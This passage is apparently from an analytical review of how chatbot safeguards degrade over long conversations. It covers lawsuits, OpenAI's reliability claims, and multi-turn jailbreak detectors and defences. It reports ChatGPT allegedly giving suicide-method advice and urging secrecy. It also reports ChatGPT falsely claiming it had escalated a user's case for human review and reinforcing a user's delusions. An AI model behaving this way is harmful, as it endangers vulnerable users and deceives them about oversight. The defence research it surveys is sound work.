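### A formula for the tipping point

Johnson and Huo believe they can calculate in advance when a model's output will turn from good to bad. Their work received a good deal of press attention when the journal *Patterns* published it on 8 October 2026. The February preprint, Johnson and Huo's *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), gives this formula:

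n* = Σ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) exp(Pᵢ·B / T) ÷ [(B·D − B·B) exp(B·B / T)]

B and D are lists of numbers that represent good and bad answers inside the model. For a question about the shape of the Earth, the researchers calculate B by averaging the model's internal state over six phrases such as "The Earth is round", and D by averaging it over six such as "The Earth is flat". Each Pᵢ represents one item in the conversation so far, T is a constant that depends on the model's design, and a dot between two symbols measures how strongly they point the same way. The result, n*, is the number of good items the model will produce before the first bad one, rounded up.

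The numerator shows whether the conversation leans towards good or bad answers. If it leans towards bad ones, the model fails at once. The denominator is positive when good answers point more strongly towards D than towards B, which can happen if the two kinds of answer lie close together. Each good answer then pulls the model a little further towards a bad one. If the denominator is negative, the model can keep giving good answers.

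Johnson and Huo illustrate this with two-dimensional values, B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5). The conversation consists of a neutral question at (0.4, −0.3), two other remarks, and the question again. With T set to 1, the formula gives one good answer before the first bad one when the remarks are at (0.2, 0.2), which lean towards D, and four when they are at (−0.2, −0.2). The history alone changes the outcome, which fits the general pattern in the experiments on context poisoning.

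The idea is much stronger than the evidence for it. In the February paper, Johnson and Huo asked six models whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. The models had 124 to 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and GPT-OSS-20B has about 50 times as many as the largest of them. The formula correctly predicted whether the failure would be immediate or delayed in 16 of the 18 cases. Always guessing "immediate" would have been right in 13, or 72%. A method with that accuracy would get 16 or more right about 9% of the time, so the formula's advantage could be luck.

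Some of the agreement also seems to follow from the definitions. The method predicts an immediate failure if the text is at least as close to D as to B after the model writes one token, and the paper's token-level measurement records an immediate failure under the same condition. In a separate, more informative check, Claude labelled the models' complete sentences as good or bad, and these labels agreed with the token-level results in 16 of 18 cases. Both disagreements involved negation, such as "The Earth is not flat", which uses nearly the same words as the false claim.

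Besides harmful and incorrect sentences, the "bad" category included off-topic and degenerate ones, which very small models produce all the time. GPT-2, the best-known of the six models, was not trained to refuse anything. A formula that predicts when GPT-2 will begin to ramble may therefore be of little use for predicting when a modern chatbot will stop refusing.

In their May paper, Johnson and Huo added the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia-12B and reported 19 correct predictions out of 21. They also claim support from tests of ten commercial chatbots by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. But they could not apply the formula to those chatbots, because their internal workings are not public, and only compared its general properties with the reported failures. The Stanford analysis doesn't test the formula directly either, because it used labels on messages, not the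 models' internal states. Its main finding, that bad content tends to follow bad content, would also be expected if models merely stay consistent with their earlier replies.

Wei Xing, an AI lecturer at the University of Sheffield who was not involved in the work, made similar criticisms in Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*. He said that the simplified model cannot represent safety training, the main defence in current chatbots, and compared it to explaining a whole car by studying one spark plug. Johnson replied that the models they tested have the same basic design as leading systems and that some of the work used models with billions of parameters. Both points are true, but neither deals with the missing safety training. Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* adds that the formula works less well when several answers compete, as they usually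 do in open-ended conversation. (Johnson co-founded a consultancy that advises on AI deployment, which the February paper discloses as not directly related.)

If the formula did work on current models, using it would take little computation, only a few extra calculations for each token. It would have to predict an unsafe reply before it appeared, without too many false alarms, and do so better than a simple count of earlier unsafe replies. Johnson and Huo have not published such a comparison.

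## Long conversations without an attacker: ChatGPT and users in distress

The simulated user in Salmani and Lewis's experiment kept returning to one subject because it was instructed to. A person in distress may do the same for weeks without trying to bypass any safeguards. They might describe their mood, ask for reassurance and mention an idea that frightens them. If a model's safety depends on the conversation history, its safeguards can fail in these conversations much as they do against an attacker.

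### The Raine lawsuit

In August 2025, Maria and Matt Raine of California sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had died by suicide in April. According to Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Adam had started using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024 and later began to confide in it. In a message from March, taken from transcripts the family provided, he called the chatbot his only friend.

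Most of what is publicly known about the conversations comes from the parents' complaint. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* summarises the complaint as saying that Adam raised concerns about his mental health in November and began talking about suicide in January. The Raines allege that ChatGPT advised him on methods, helped him write a letter and suggested how to hide an earlier attempt. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign so that someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly discouraged him. The family's lawyers say OpenAI's executives knew of safety problems with GPT-4o, the model he used, and released it anyway to beat competitors.

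OpenAI first expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the filing. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it asked people to reserve judgment on this group of lawsuits, saying that initial filings often leave out many of the circumstances.

No court appears to have ruled on whether the allegations are true. On 3 February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped the Raines' case with eleven others against OpenAI, over Matthew Raine's opposition, and paused all of them until a trial judge took over. In the latest reported step, on 4 August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

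Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight states also sued OpenAI on 14 October. Oregon followed on 17 November. Its complaint repeats earlier allegations about Adam Raine's conversations, but that doesn't make them findings.

The allegations describe two different kinds of failure. One is giving advice on methods, which refusal training and output filters are supposed to prevent and which a judge could recognise in a single reply. The other is discouraging a boy from letting his family find out, which is harder to detect because such a reply contains no dangerous information and may sound kind. A filter that looks for instructions would probably let it through.

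Even if a court accepted every allegation, that would not show that the length of the conversations was to blame. A researcher would have to compare the model's replies to similar messages early and late in a conversation, or send one of the late messages in a new chat. The transcripts might allow the first test. The second is harder now because OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT in February 2026.

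### What OpenAI acknowledged

On 26 August 2025, shortly after the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). It wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that some of the model's safety training can "degrade" as a conversation gets longer. In OpenAI's example, the chatbot responds to a first mention of suicidal intent by recommending a crisis hotline, as it should, but many messages later it might give an answer that its safeguards are meant to prevent.

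I think OpenAI's statement is fairly strong evidence that the problem was real, because the company had little to gain from making it in the week of the lawsuit and has far more conversations to learn from than any outside researcher. But OpenAI did not say how many messages it takes for the problem to appear, how often it happens or what causes it. The statement was also about ChatGPT in general, so OpenAI did not admit that this happened to Adam Raine.

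The hotline example could also occur if the failure rate stayed constant, since someone who writes for months gives the model many chances to fail. "Degrade" implies that the failure rate rises as a conversation goes on, but the post didn't report how often responses were safe at different points in a conversation.

OpenAI named a second weakness in the same post. Its classifiers are supposed to block replies that go against the model's safety training, but they sometimes rated content as less serious than it was. If the training fails late in a long conversation and the classifier also misses the reply, the user has no further automatic protection.

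### Changes in the autumn of 2025

In September, OpenAI announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system chooses a model separately for each message and switches only temporarily (quoted in Willison, 2025). A user could therefore get a more careful model mid-chat without starting again.

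Changing models helps only if the system recognises that a message is sensitive. The second model presumably still has to read the earlier conversation to reply sensibly, so if that history makes an unsafe answer more likely, the change may reduce the risk but doesn't remove its cause.

On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. It reported the results on 27 October in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), claiming that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations". OpenAI tested them on a new set of long conversations, based on real situations and chosen because the models were more likely to fail in them.

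OpenAI does not define reliability or say how many conversations there were, how long they were, or who or what judged them. heise online's *ChatGPT* interprets reliability as following OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which is plausible but not stated in the announcement. Georgetown Law criticized the announcement more broadly, saying OpenAI had not described in detail how it identified problematic exchanges.

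The missing definition matters a great deal in a long conversation. Suppose conversations have 50 replies and, for simplicity, that failures are independent. If 95% of one model's replies are safe, only about 8% of its conversations contain no failure. If 95% of another model's conversations contain no failure, about 99.9% of its replies are safe. Both models could be called 95% reliable, but the second would be much safer for a person in crisis.

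A chart published with the claim compares the October version of GPT-5 with earlier models in long conversations that included requests for self-harm or suicide instructions. According to OpenAI's caption, the October version is safer and its safety "holds up better over long conversations". This is the right kind of comparison for testing whether safety degrades, but it covers only requests for instructions. A model could refuse all of those and still encourage a teenager to keep a secret from his parents.

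The score also can't be compared with results from OpenAI's other tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the October version avoided forbidden content in 89.0% of its standard hard cases involving self-harm instructions, up from 80.5% in August. The score for long conversations was over 95%, much more likely because the two sets of cases differ in difficulty, or the two scores measure different things, than because the model got safer as people kept talking.

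Choosing cases where earlier models did badly can also exaggerate an improvement, as it may have done in *MultiBreak*. OpenAI could check for this by rerunning the old model on the same cases.

Clinicians who rated the model's answers for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. They still found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide (n=630; OpenAI does not say whether this counts ratings or replies).

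### Improvements without a starting rate

In October, OpenAI's automated test of more than 1,000 hard conversations about self-harm and suicide rated the old version of GPT-5 77% compliant with the desired behaviour and the new version 91% compliant. This improvement can be described as a gain of 14 percentage points, an 18% increase in good responses, or a 61% reduction in bad ones. Because OpenAI published both rates, readers can see that 9% of the new version's responses in this test still fell short.

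OpenAI estimated that the update had cut responses that did not fully comply in real conversations by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject, but it did not publish how common such responses were before or after. An 80% reduction leaves 20% of the earlier failures, so it does not follow that more than 20% of all responses still fell short, as heise online concluded. If 10% of responses had fallen short before the update, for example, 2% would fall short after it.

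In May 2026, with the announcement that introduced safety summaries for carrying warnings between chats, OpenAI reported results for long single conversations. Safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It gave no rates before or after. If the figures are relative increases in the share of safe responses, as the wording suggests, they fit very different outcomes:

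| Safe responses before | After a 50% improvement | After a 16% improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 23% |
| 40% | 60% | 46% |
| 60% | 90% | 70% |
| 80% | Not possible | 93% |

The failure rate in suicide and self-harm cases could therefore have ended up at 10%, 70% or some other figure. The larger relative improvement in those cases also doesn't show that ChatGPT now handles them better than threats to other people. The share of cases it handles well might have risen from 20% to 30% for suicide and self-harm, and from 80% to 93% for threats to others.

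As with the results across several chats, we can calculate only upper limits. Before the update, the model responded safely in at most 67% of the suicide and self-harm cases and at most 86% of the harm-to-others cases. OpenAI had chosen all of these cases because they were challenging.

In October, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT was over 95% reliable in hard long conversations. Seven months later, it reported a test of long conversations in which at least a third of responses about suicide and self-harm had been unsafe before its latest changes. Both results can be true, because the tests used different cases and possibly different models. But anyone who took "over 95%" as a general description of ChatGPT's safety in long conversations would have been badly misled.

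The May test also seems to have measured a different problem from the one OpenAI described in August 2025. In the hotline example, the model eventually gives an answer that it would have refused to give at the start. In May, OpenAI tested whether the model detected that earlier messages had changed the meaning of a later request. Suppose a man writes that he can't see a reason to go on, and forty messages later asks for help dividing his belongings among his friends. Helping would have been fine if he had opened with that request, but the model has to use his earlier message to detect that it no longer is.

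Fixing one of these problems could make the other worse. A model that gives less weight to old messages might be harder to wear down, but it would be more likely to miss the man's earlier warning.

### How many people this affects

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. If the share had stayed the same, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

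The estimate is rough because, OpenAI warns, such conversations are hard to detect, and finding a useful share of them means accepting some false positives. Still, a failure rate that would look excellent in a laboratory test could affect thousands of people. If 0.5% of the users in these conversations received one seriously unsafe reply, that would be nearly 7,000 people every week. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the real figure is higher or lower.

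### Evidence from outside OpenAI

The best-known independent result is from Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates technology for families. Its institute for young people and AI tested ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 18, and called it an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026. The chatbot offered no hotline, professional or other source of help in response to 25% of the more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. These figures come from Oregon's complaint, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026), and Oregon has a reason to pick the most damaging ones.

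That report doesn't say how much conversation came before each prompt. If there was none, a quarter of the replies failed in the situation where OpenAI says its safeguards work best. To measure the effect of length, the testers would need to send the same prompts after a long harmless chat, a comparison that Salmani and Lewis's experiment lacked.

The Stanford researchers behind the collection that Johnson and Huo analysed studied real conversations instead. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, they found that a user presents a grandiose or paranoid idea, the model affirms it, and the exchange escalates because the model keeps offering attention and reassurance without the objections a friend or therapist would raise. One participant died by suicide. The collection comes from people who reported harm, so it can show how such conversations develop but not how common they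 are.

In a more recent lawsuit over medical advice, the parents of Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o helped her plan to stop taking her medicine in early 2026 and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. She died soon after her last dose. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that The New York Times reviewed her chats and found that she had expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. No court has ruled on the allegations, and OpenAI says newer models are better at recognising when someone may need urgent care.

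If the account is accurate, the user gave the model 158 warnings, and some of its replies reassured her anyway. An attacker, by contrast, tries to keep signs of danger out of the conversation.

### Allan Brooks's transcripts

Allan Brooks, a small-business owner in Canada with no history of mental illness, talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours in May 2025, in a conversation of more than a million words. ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next, according to Nolan's *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (2025). He stopped believing this after about three weeks, with help from Google's chatbot Gemini.

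This case is better documented than most because Brooks gave his full transcripts to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, reports that ChatGPT also told Brooks he had found critical weaknesses in the internet, urged him to contact the US National Security Agency and encouraged him to build science-fiction weapons. (Brooks is suing OpenAI too, in one of the twelve coordinated cases, but Adler worked from the transcripts and not from the complaint.)

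When Brooks finally realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When Brooks questioned this, ChatGPT insisted that his distress had triggered an automatic alert and that it had also raised one manually. A few hours later it told him that the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident".

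ChatGPT had no basis for these claims. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that the chatbot could not request a human review or see whether an automatic system had flagged the conversation. The claims were convincing enough that Adler, after four years at the company, had written to OpenAI to check whether it had added the feature.

ChatGPT's claim was believable partly because OpenAI does send some conversations to human reviewers when it detects that a user is planning to harm others. A user can't tell from the chat whether that has happened, and when Brooks asked the chatbot again, it only gave more detail. Someone in a crisis might stop looking for help because he thinks help is already coming. Brooks later contacted OpenAI's support staff, but even after he described severe psychological harm, he received generic replies, including advice on changing what ChatGPT called him.

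### Which messages were flagged, and when

The real flags in this case came months later, when Adler ran some of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab's classifiers on the transcripts. These classifiers, released in March 2025, label how a chatbot treats a user's feelings and beliefs. In a sample of 200 messages, they labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was special, as TechCrunch reported in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*.

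The result shows that OpenAI had tools that could have detected the pattern. It doesn't show that the company received warnings and ignored them, because OpenAI had not committed to using these classifiers on its product. Adler told Fortune that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

Judging how abnormal these percentages are requires knowing how often the same classifiers flag ordinary conversations, since a chatbot also agrees with most people who ask it to check a recipe or tidy up a letter. It would also help to know whether the rate in Brooks's chats was high from the first day or rose over the three weeks. A high rate from the start would suggest that GPT-4o was too agreeable to begin with, while a rising rate would suggest that the conversation made it worse.

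A single message of this kind rarely looks dangerous. Telling a user that his idea is original is ordinary encouragement, and a filter that blocked it would be unreasonable. But the same sentence can do harm when the chatbot repeats it for the hundredth time to a man who believes that the fate of the world depends on him. The user also made no forbidden request for the model to refuse, so a test that measures only refusals would have missed the episode.

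OpenAI told Fortune that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since strengthened safeguards and begun encouraging breaks in long sessions. Adler suggests going further and nudging users to end very long chats and start new ones. For Brooks this might have worked well, since a new chat would have contained none of the praise and shared theories that the old one had built up. (Gemini had taken no part in that conversation either, which may be one reason it could help.)

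A new chat could be dangerous for someone who has told ChatGPT that he wants to die, unless a safety summary carried that information over. The software would need to detect whether a user is in distress before suggesting a new chat.

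## Safeguards that read the whole conversation

Most of ChatGPT's compliments to Allan Brooks look harmless when read separately, and so do the library chatbot's four clues about a borrower. To recognise either problem, a safeguard has to take the earlier messages into account. Some such safeguards score the conversation and raise an alarm, while others block a message before the model receives it or change how the model replies.

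### A detector that works in two stages

Hu, Salih and colleagues at Zscaler, a cloud security company, designed a detector that reads the most recent messages in a conversation, up to 24. They published their results in June 2026 in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*.

In the first stage, a small language model called an encoder processes each message separately, with a marker showing whether the user or the chatbot wrote it. The encoder reads at most 256 tokens of each message and produces a list of 768 numbers that summarises the message, plus a similar list for each token.

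The second stage works on the sequence of summaries. Each summary is labeled with its position and author, so the same question is represented differently at message 3 and message 19. Another network compares every summary with every other, which can reveal patterns such as a user returning to a subject that the chatbot refused to discuss. This network can also use the lists for individual tokens, in case a particular word matters. It combines everything into one list of numbers for the conversation and converts that into a probability that the conversation is a jailbreak. The detector raises an alarm if the probability passes a threshold, which was 0.5 in the main test. The probability depends only on the conversation up to the user's last message, so the chatbot's reply to that message is left out.

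The two stages are meant to save computation. A network that reads a whole conversation at once compares every token with every other token. For 24 messages of 256 tokens, each layer makes 6,144 × 6,144, or about 37.7 million, comparisons. Comparing tokens only within their own message takes 24 × 256 × 256, or about 1.6 million, and the second stage adds relatively few. A service could also store the results for old messages and encode only the new one. But Hu, Salih and colleagues base their claim of a saving on the design and give no running times.

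They trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, about half of them jailbreaks, and tested it on 14,038 others, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Same encoder, with the summaries averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four messages only | 36.2% | 3.4% |

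The full system outperformed Claude Opus 4.7, but a more informative comparison is with the version that averages the summaries, which has the same encoder and lacks only the second stage. That version did about as well as Opus 4.7, so nearly 100,000 relevant examples were enough for a small model to roughly match a much larger general one. Adding the second stage caught another 16.5% of the attacks and raised fewer false alarms.

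When the researchers removed the second stage's access to individual tokens, it still caught 90.8% of attacks, but false alarms rose to 5.1%. They found that this version tended to flag harmless instructional conversations. A tutorial also gets more specific with each message, so its overall progression can resemble an escalating attack.

Claude may have been at a disadvantage in this test. The researchers removed duplicates, but the training and test conversations still share many types of attack. The researchers also generated 3,211 of the 5,856 test attacks, and more than a third of the harmless test conversations came from a collection of machine-written dialogues.

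The published results don't show how early the detector warns. An alarm at message 4 might prevent a harmful answer that the chatbot would already have given by message 12. Hu, Salih and colleagues define the warning time as the first message at which the probability reaches the threshold, but they measured accuracy by scoring whole conversations. *SafeDream* (2026) proposes a useful measure called lead, the number of turns from the alarm to the point where the chatbot complies, which is negative if the alarm comes too late.

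A service that warns early has to score the conversation after every message, and each score is another chance for a false alarm. The 2.8% rate comes from one score per conversation, so it would probably be higher in live use.

### Synthetic conversations and real ones

A study from September 2026 shows how misleading machine-written harmless conversations can be. Sheta and Masoudi (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, and two colleagues at the University of Louisville adapted GradSafe, an existing detector for single prompts. GradSafe calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make it more likely to begin its reply with "Sure". This set of changes is a gradient, and dangerous requests tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction. The score for a text x is

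S(x) = cos(g(x), g_unsafe)

Here g(x) is the gradient for the text and g_unsafe is the average gradient for a set of known dangerous requests. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The researchers scored the user's messages one at a time, in overlapping groups of up to seven, and all together. For single messages and groups, a conversation's score was the highest that any of its messages or groups received. The attacks were the 537 conversations that Scale AI's human testers produced in 2024. The researchers compared these with 183 harmless conversations written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and with 2,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, chosen to match the attacks in length.

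With groups of three messages on Llama 3.1 8B, a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen synthetic conversation 98% of the time. Against the real conversations this fell to 76%, where guessing would give 50%. The false alarms were worse. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. (Some of the real conversations contained jailbreak templates, so a few of those alarms may have been justified.)

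Scoring messages individually worked best on Llama, at 81%, and scoring the whole history worked worst of the main settings, at 74%. This seems to contradict the idea that a detector needs the conversation. On a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, scoring the whole history worked best, but no setting got above 59%. A different detector, in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), did better with the user's earlier messages. It missed 4.2% of harmful conversations and falsely flagged 22.0% of harmless ones, compared with 6.3% and 51.2% when it scored each message alone.

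How much the conversation history helps a detector seems to depend on how the detector uses it. GradSafe takes its reference direction from single requests, and adding ordinary messages can obscure the dangerous one. Zscaler's second stage learns from examples how messages relate to one another. However, using a reference direction taken from conversations did not improve GradSafe in a pilot with 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations, so this difference does not fully explain why one detector benefits more from the history.

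Zscaler's test included 2,800 real conversations from the collection that Sheta and Masoudi used. A separate false-alarm rate for these conversations would be a better guide to live use than the overall rate of 2.8%.

### When attacks are rare

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and falsely flags 1% of harmless conversations. In a million conversations, it would catch 95 of the 100 attacks and flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless conversations. That is about 105 false alarms for each attack caught.

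In general,

false alarms per attack caught = f × (1 − b) ÷ (c × b)

where b is the share of conversations that are attacks, c is the share of attacks caught and f is the share of harmless conversations flagged. With the two-stage detector's 92.1% and 2.8%, and the same rarity of attacks, there would be about 304 false alarms for each attack caught. In Zscaler's own test, 95.9% of the alarms were correct, mainly because 42% of the conversations were attacks.

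The share of attacks differs between services. At one in 100, the detector in the example would raise only about one false alarm for each attack caught. Lowering the false-alarm rate is usually more useful than catching the last few attacks. At one attack in 10,000, raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would reduce false alarms from 105 to 100 per attack caught, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would reduce them to about five.

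A rate of 105 false alarms per attack is too high if each alarm closes the user's account, but it may be acceptable if each alarm triggers a slower, more accurate check. If that second check clears 95% of the false alarms and confirms 95% of the real attacks, about 500 false alarms and 90 attacks remain, or between five and six false alarms per attack. This assumes that the two checks make different mistakes, which is unlikely if both were trained on the same examples.

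### Steering a dialogue away from unsafe states

Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, took an idea from robotics. An engineer who wants to keep a robot arm from hitting anyone can define a set of safe positions and allow only movements after which the arm can still stay inside it. The researchers treat a conversation in a similar way. In place of a position, it has a state, a list of numbers that a small network updates with each message:

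x_k = f(x_(k-1), u_k)

Here x_k is the state after turn k, u_k represents the user's message and f is the network. Another network predicts how a judge would rate the chatbot's next reply, using the previous state and the new message:

h = P(unsafe) − P(most likely safe rating)

The filter blocks the message if h + η is at least 0, where η is a safety margin. With η at 0, it blocks a message only if an unsafe reply is at least as likely as any one of the safe ratings. A larger margin makes it block sooner. The model never receives a blocked message.

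The researchers prove that a conversation stays safe if it meets certain conditions. The proof applies to their learned approximation of a conversation, and a real chatbot can behave differently. In practice, they also assume that the attacks in their training data are the worst a user could send, though users can invent new ones.

With a margin of 0.001, the filter reduced the success rate of ActorAttack, an automated multi-turn attack, from 60.0% to 3.5% on GPT-4o, which also judged the replies. Crescendo's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 56.5% to 26.0%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ActorAttack's rate fell from 20.0% to 4.0% and Crescendo's from 21.5% to 12.0%. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

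The same margin made Llama 3 8B much less useful. Its score on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, dropped from 66.0% to 46.7%, because the filter blocked general-knowledge questions unlike its training data. If blocked questions account for the whole drop, the filter blocked about 29% of the questions the model would have answered correctly. With no margin, the score was 64.5%, but Crescendo succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 45% without the filter.

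Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, later tested the filter on Llama 3.1 8B against seven attacks. It cut ActorAttack's success rate from 45.0% to 7.5%, but Crescendo's only from 74.2% to 60.0% and Chain of Attack's from 98.3% to 87.4%. The filter competes with their own method, so they may have tuned it less carefully. But it had been trained on Crescendo, so its weakness can't all be due to unfamiliar attacks.

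*BarrierSteer* (2026) applies the barrier idea to the model's internal states instead of the user's messages.

### Training on whole conversations

A company can also train the model on multi-turn attacks paired with safe replies. In tests by Miah and colleagues, two earlier models trained this way reduced the average attack success rate from 74.9% to 44.4% and 37.5%. One attack, ICON, still succeeded against the better model on 80.0% of the goals.

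Miah and colleagues suspected that these models had learned to recognise particular attacks without assessing where a conversation was heading. Their method, TRACE, makes the model write a short assessment before each reply. The model lists signs of manipulation, such as a claim of authority or a gradual escalation. It then rates a harmless and a harmful interpretation of the user's aim, each from 1 to 10. Finally, it gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5 and decides whether to answer, answer cautiously or decline. Considering both interpretations is meant to keep the model from refusing just because a subject is sensitive, or complying just because a harmful request sounds innocent.

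The training data consisted of 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 about sensitive but harmless subjects. The researchers made a separate example from each user message and everything before it, so the model could learn when to keep answering as well as when to stop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the assessments used for training. In a second round, the researchers rewarded the model for accurate assessments and suitable replies. They penalized it twice as much for rating the risk one point too low as for rating it one point too high.

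In a test on Llama 3.1 8B with 120 harmful goals, TRACE reduced the attacks' average success rate from 74.9% to 14.5%. GPT-5.2 and the judges designed for the individual attacks assessed the replies. On two collections of harmless but sensitive prompts, the model fully complied 93.3% of the time, about the same as before training.

TRACE was trained on conversations from five of the seven attacks used to test it, which gave it an advantage over the other defences. The other two attacks succeeded against TRACE 20.0% and 19.2% of the time, compared with 24.2% and 20.0% against STAIR, a model trained to reason about single prompts. With 120 goals, those differences are five goals and one, which could easily be chance. TRACE's clearer advantage is that it rarely refused harmless requests, while STAIR fully answered only 53% of them.

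The assessments averaged 251 tokens per turn in harmless conversations and 521 under attack, so every reply costs more and takes longer. Retrying also still helps attackers. Against the Llama version of TRACE, a single-message attack achieved 11.7% of its goals within three attempts and 38.3% within ten.

*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) extends multi-turn training to models that accept images, using dialogues of up to ten turns. In its example, both the original and the retrained model respond safely to a single question, but only the retrained model continues to do so when the user spreads the same aim over four turns.

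### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on machine-written examples based on a "constitution", a document that describes what the classifiers should allow and block. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the reply alone. This version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

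Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier. It checks the user's prompt, then checks the reply as the model writes it, using the earlier conversation as context. The context is needed because some replies look harmless without the request. The constitution in these tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the results don't extend to fraud or self-harm.

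To compare the versions, Anthropic paid people to look for jailbreaks that would get answers to eight dangerous questions. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them. The testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older pair and two in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier. Bullwinkel and colleagues' work on Crescendo had suggested that an output filter might work better if it didn't see the conversation. Anthropic's result suggests the opposite, but two vulnerabilities are too few to be sure.

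The version intended for production has two stages. A linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude computes anyway, monitors every exchange at almost no cost. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines their scores:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The probe and the classifier make less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers do, so a second check is more useful. The whole system needs 3.5% of the extra computation that the older pair required.

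Anthropic ran this version alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, without letting it affect users. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the older pair refused only 0.073%, which makes the improvement much smaller. The exchange classifier on its own had a slightly lower refusal rate than this version, at 0.038%.

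Some of the flagged queries were presumably real attacks, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the false-alarm rate per query. The rate per conversation would be higher. If refusals fell at random, about 1% of 20-query conversations would contain one. In practice, refusals probably cluster among people who discuss dangerous substances for good reasons, like the CDC researchers during the hantavirus outbreak, so a toxicologist may see several while most users never see one.

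Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the production version. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. These results are strong evidence that breaking the system takes considerable effort, but weaker evidence that it improves on the older pair. At the older pair's rate, that many attempts would yield about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would still yield one or none about 12% of the time. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using substantial effort and automated tools.

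### Attackers who adapt, and long harmless conversations

An attacker can adapt to the chatbot's replies or to the safeguard itself, and most of these tests covered only the replies, if either:

| Safeguard | Attackers in the test | Harmless material in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage detector (Hu, Salih and colleagues) | Finished conversations | 8,182 conversations, 278 of them extended ones written by a model |
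| Gradient detector (Sheta and Masoudi) | Finished conversations | 2,000 real conversations, 580 of them long |
| Dialogue steering (Hu, Robey and Liu) | Automated attacks that respond to replies | Exam questions, sensitive prompts and short dialogues |
| TRACE (Miah and colleagues) | Automated attacks that respond to replies | Ordinary dialogues and single sensitive prompts |
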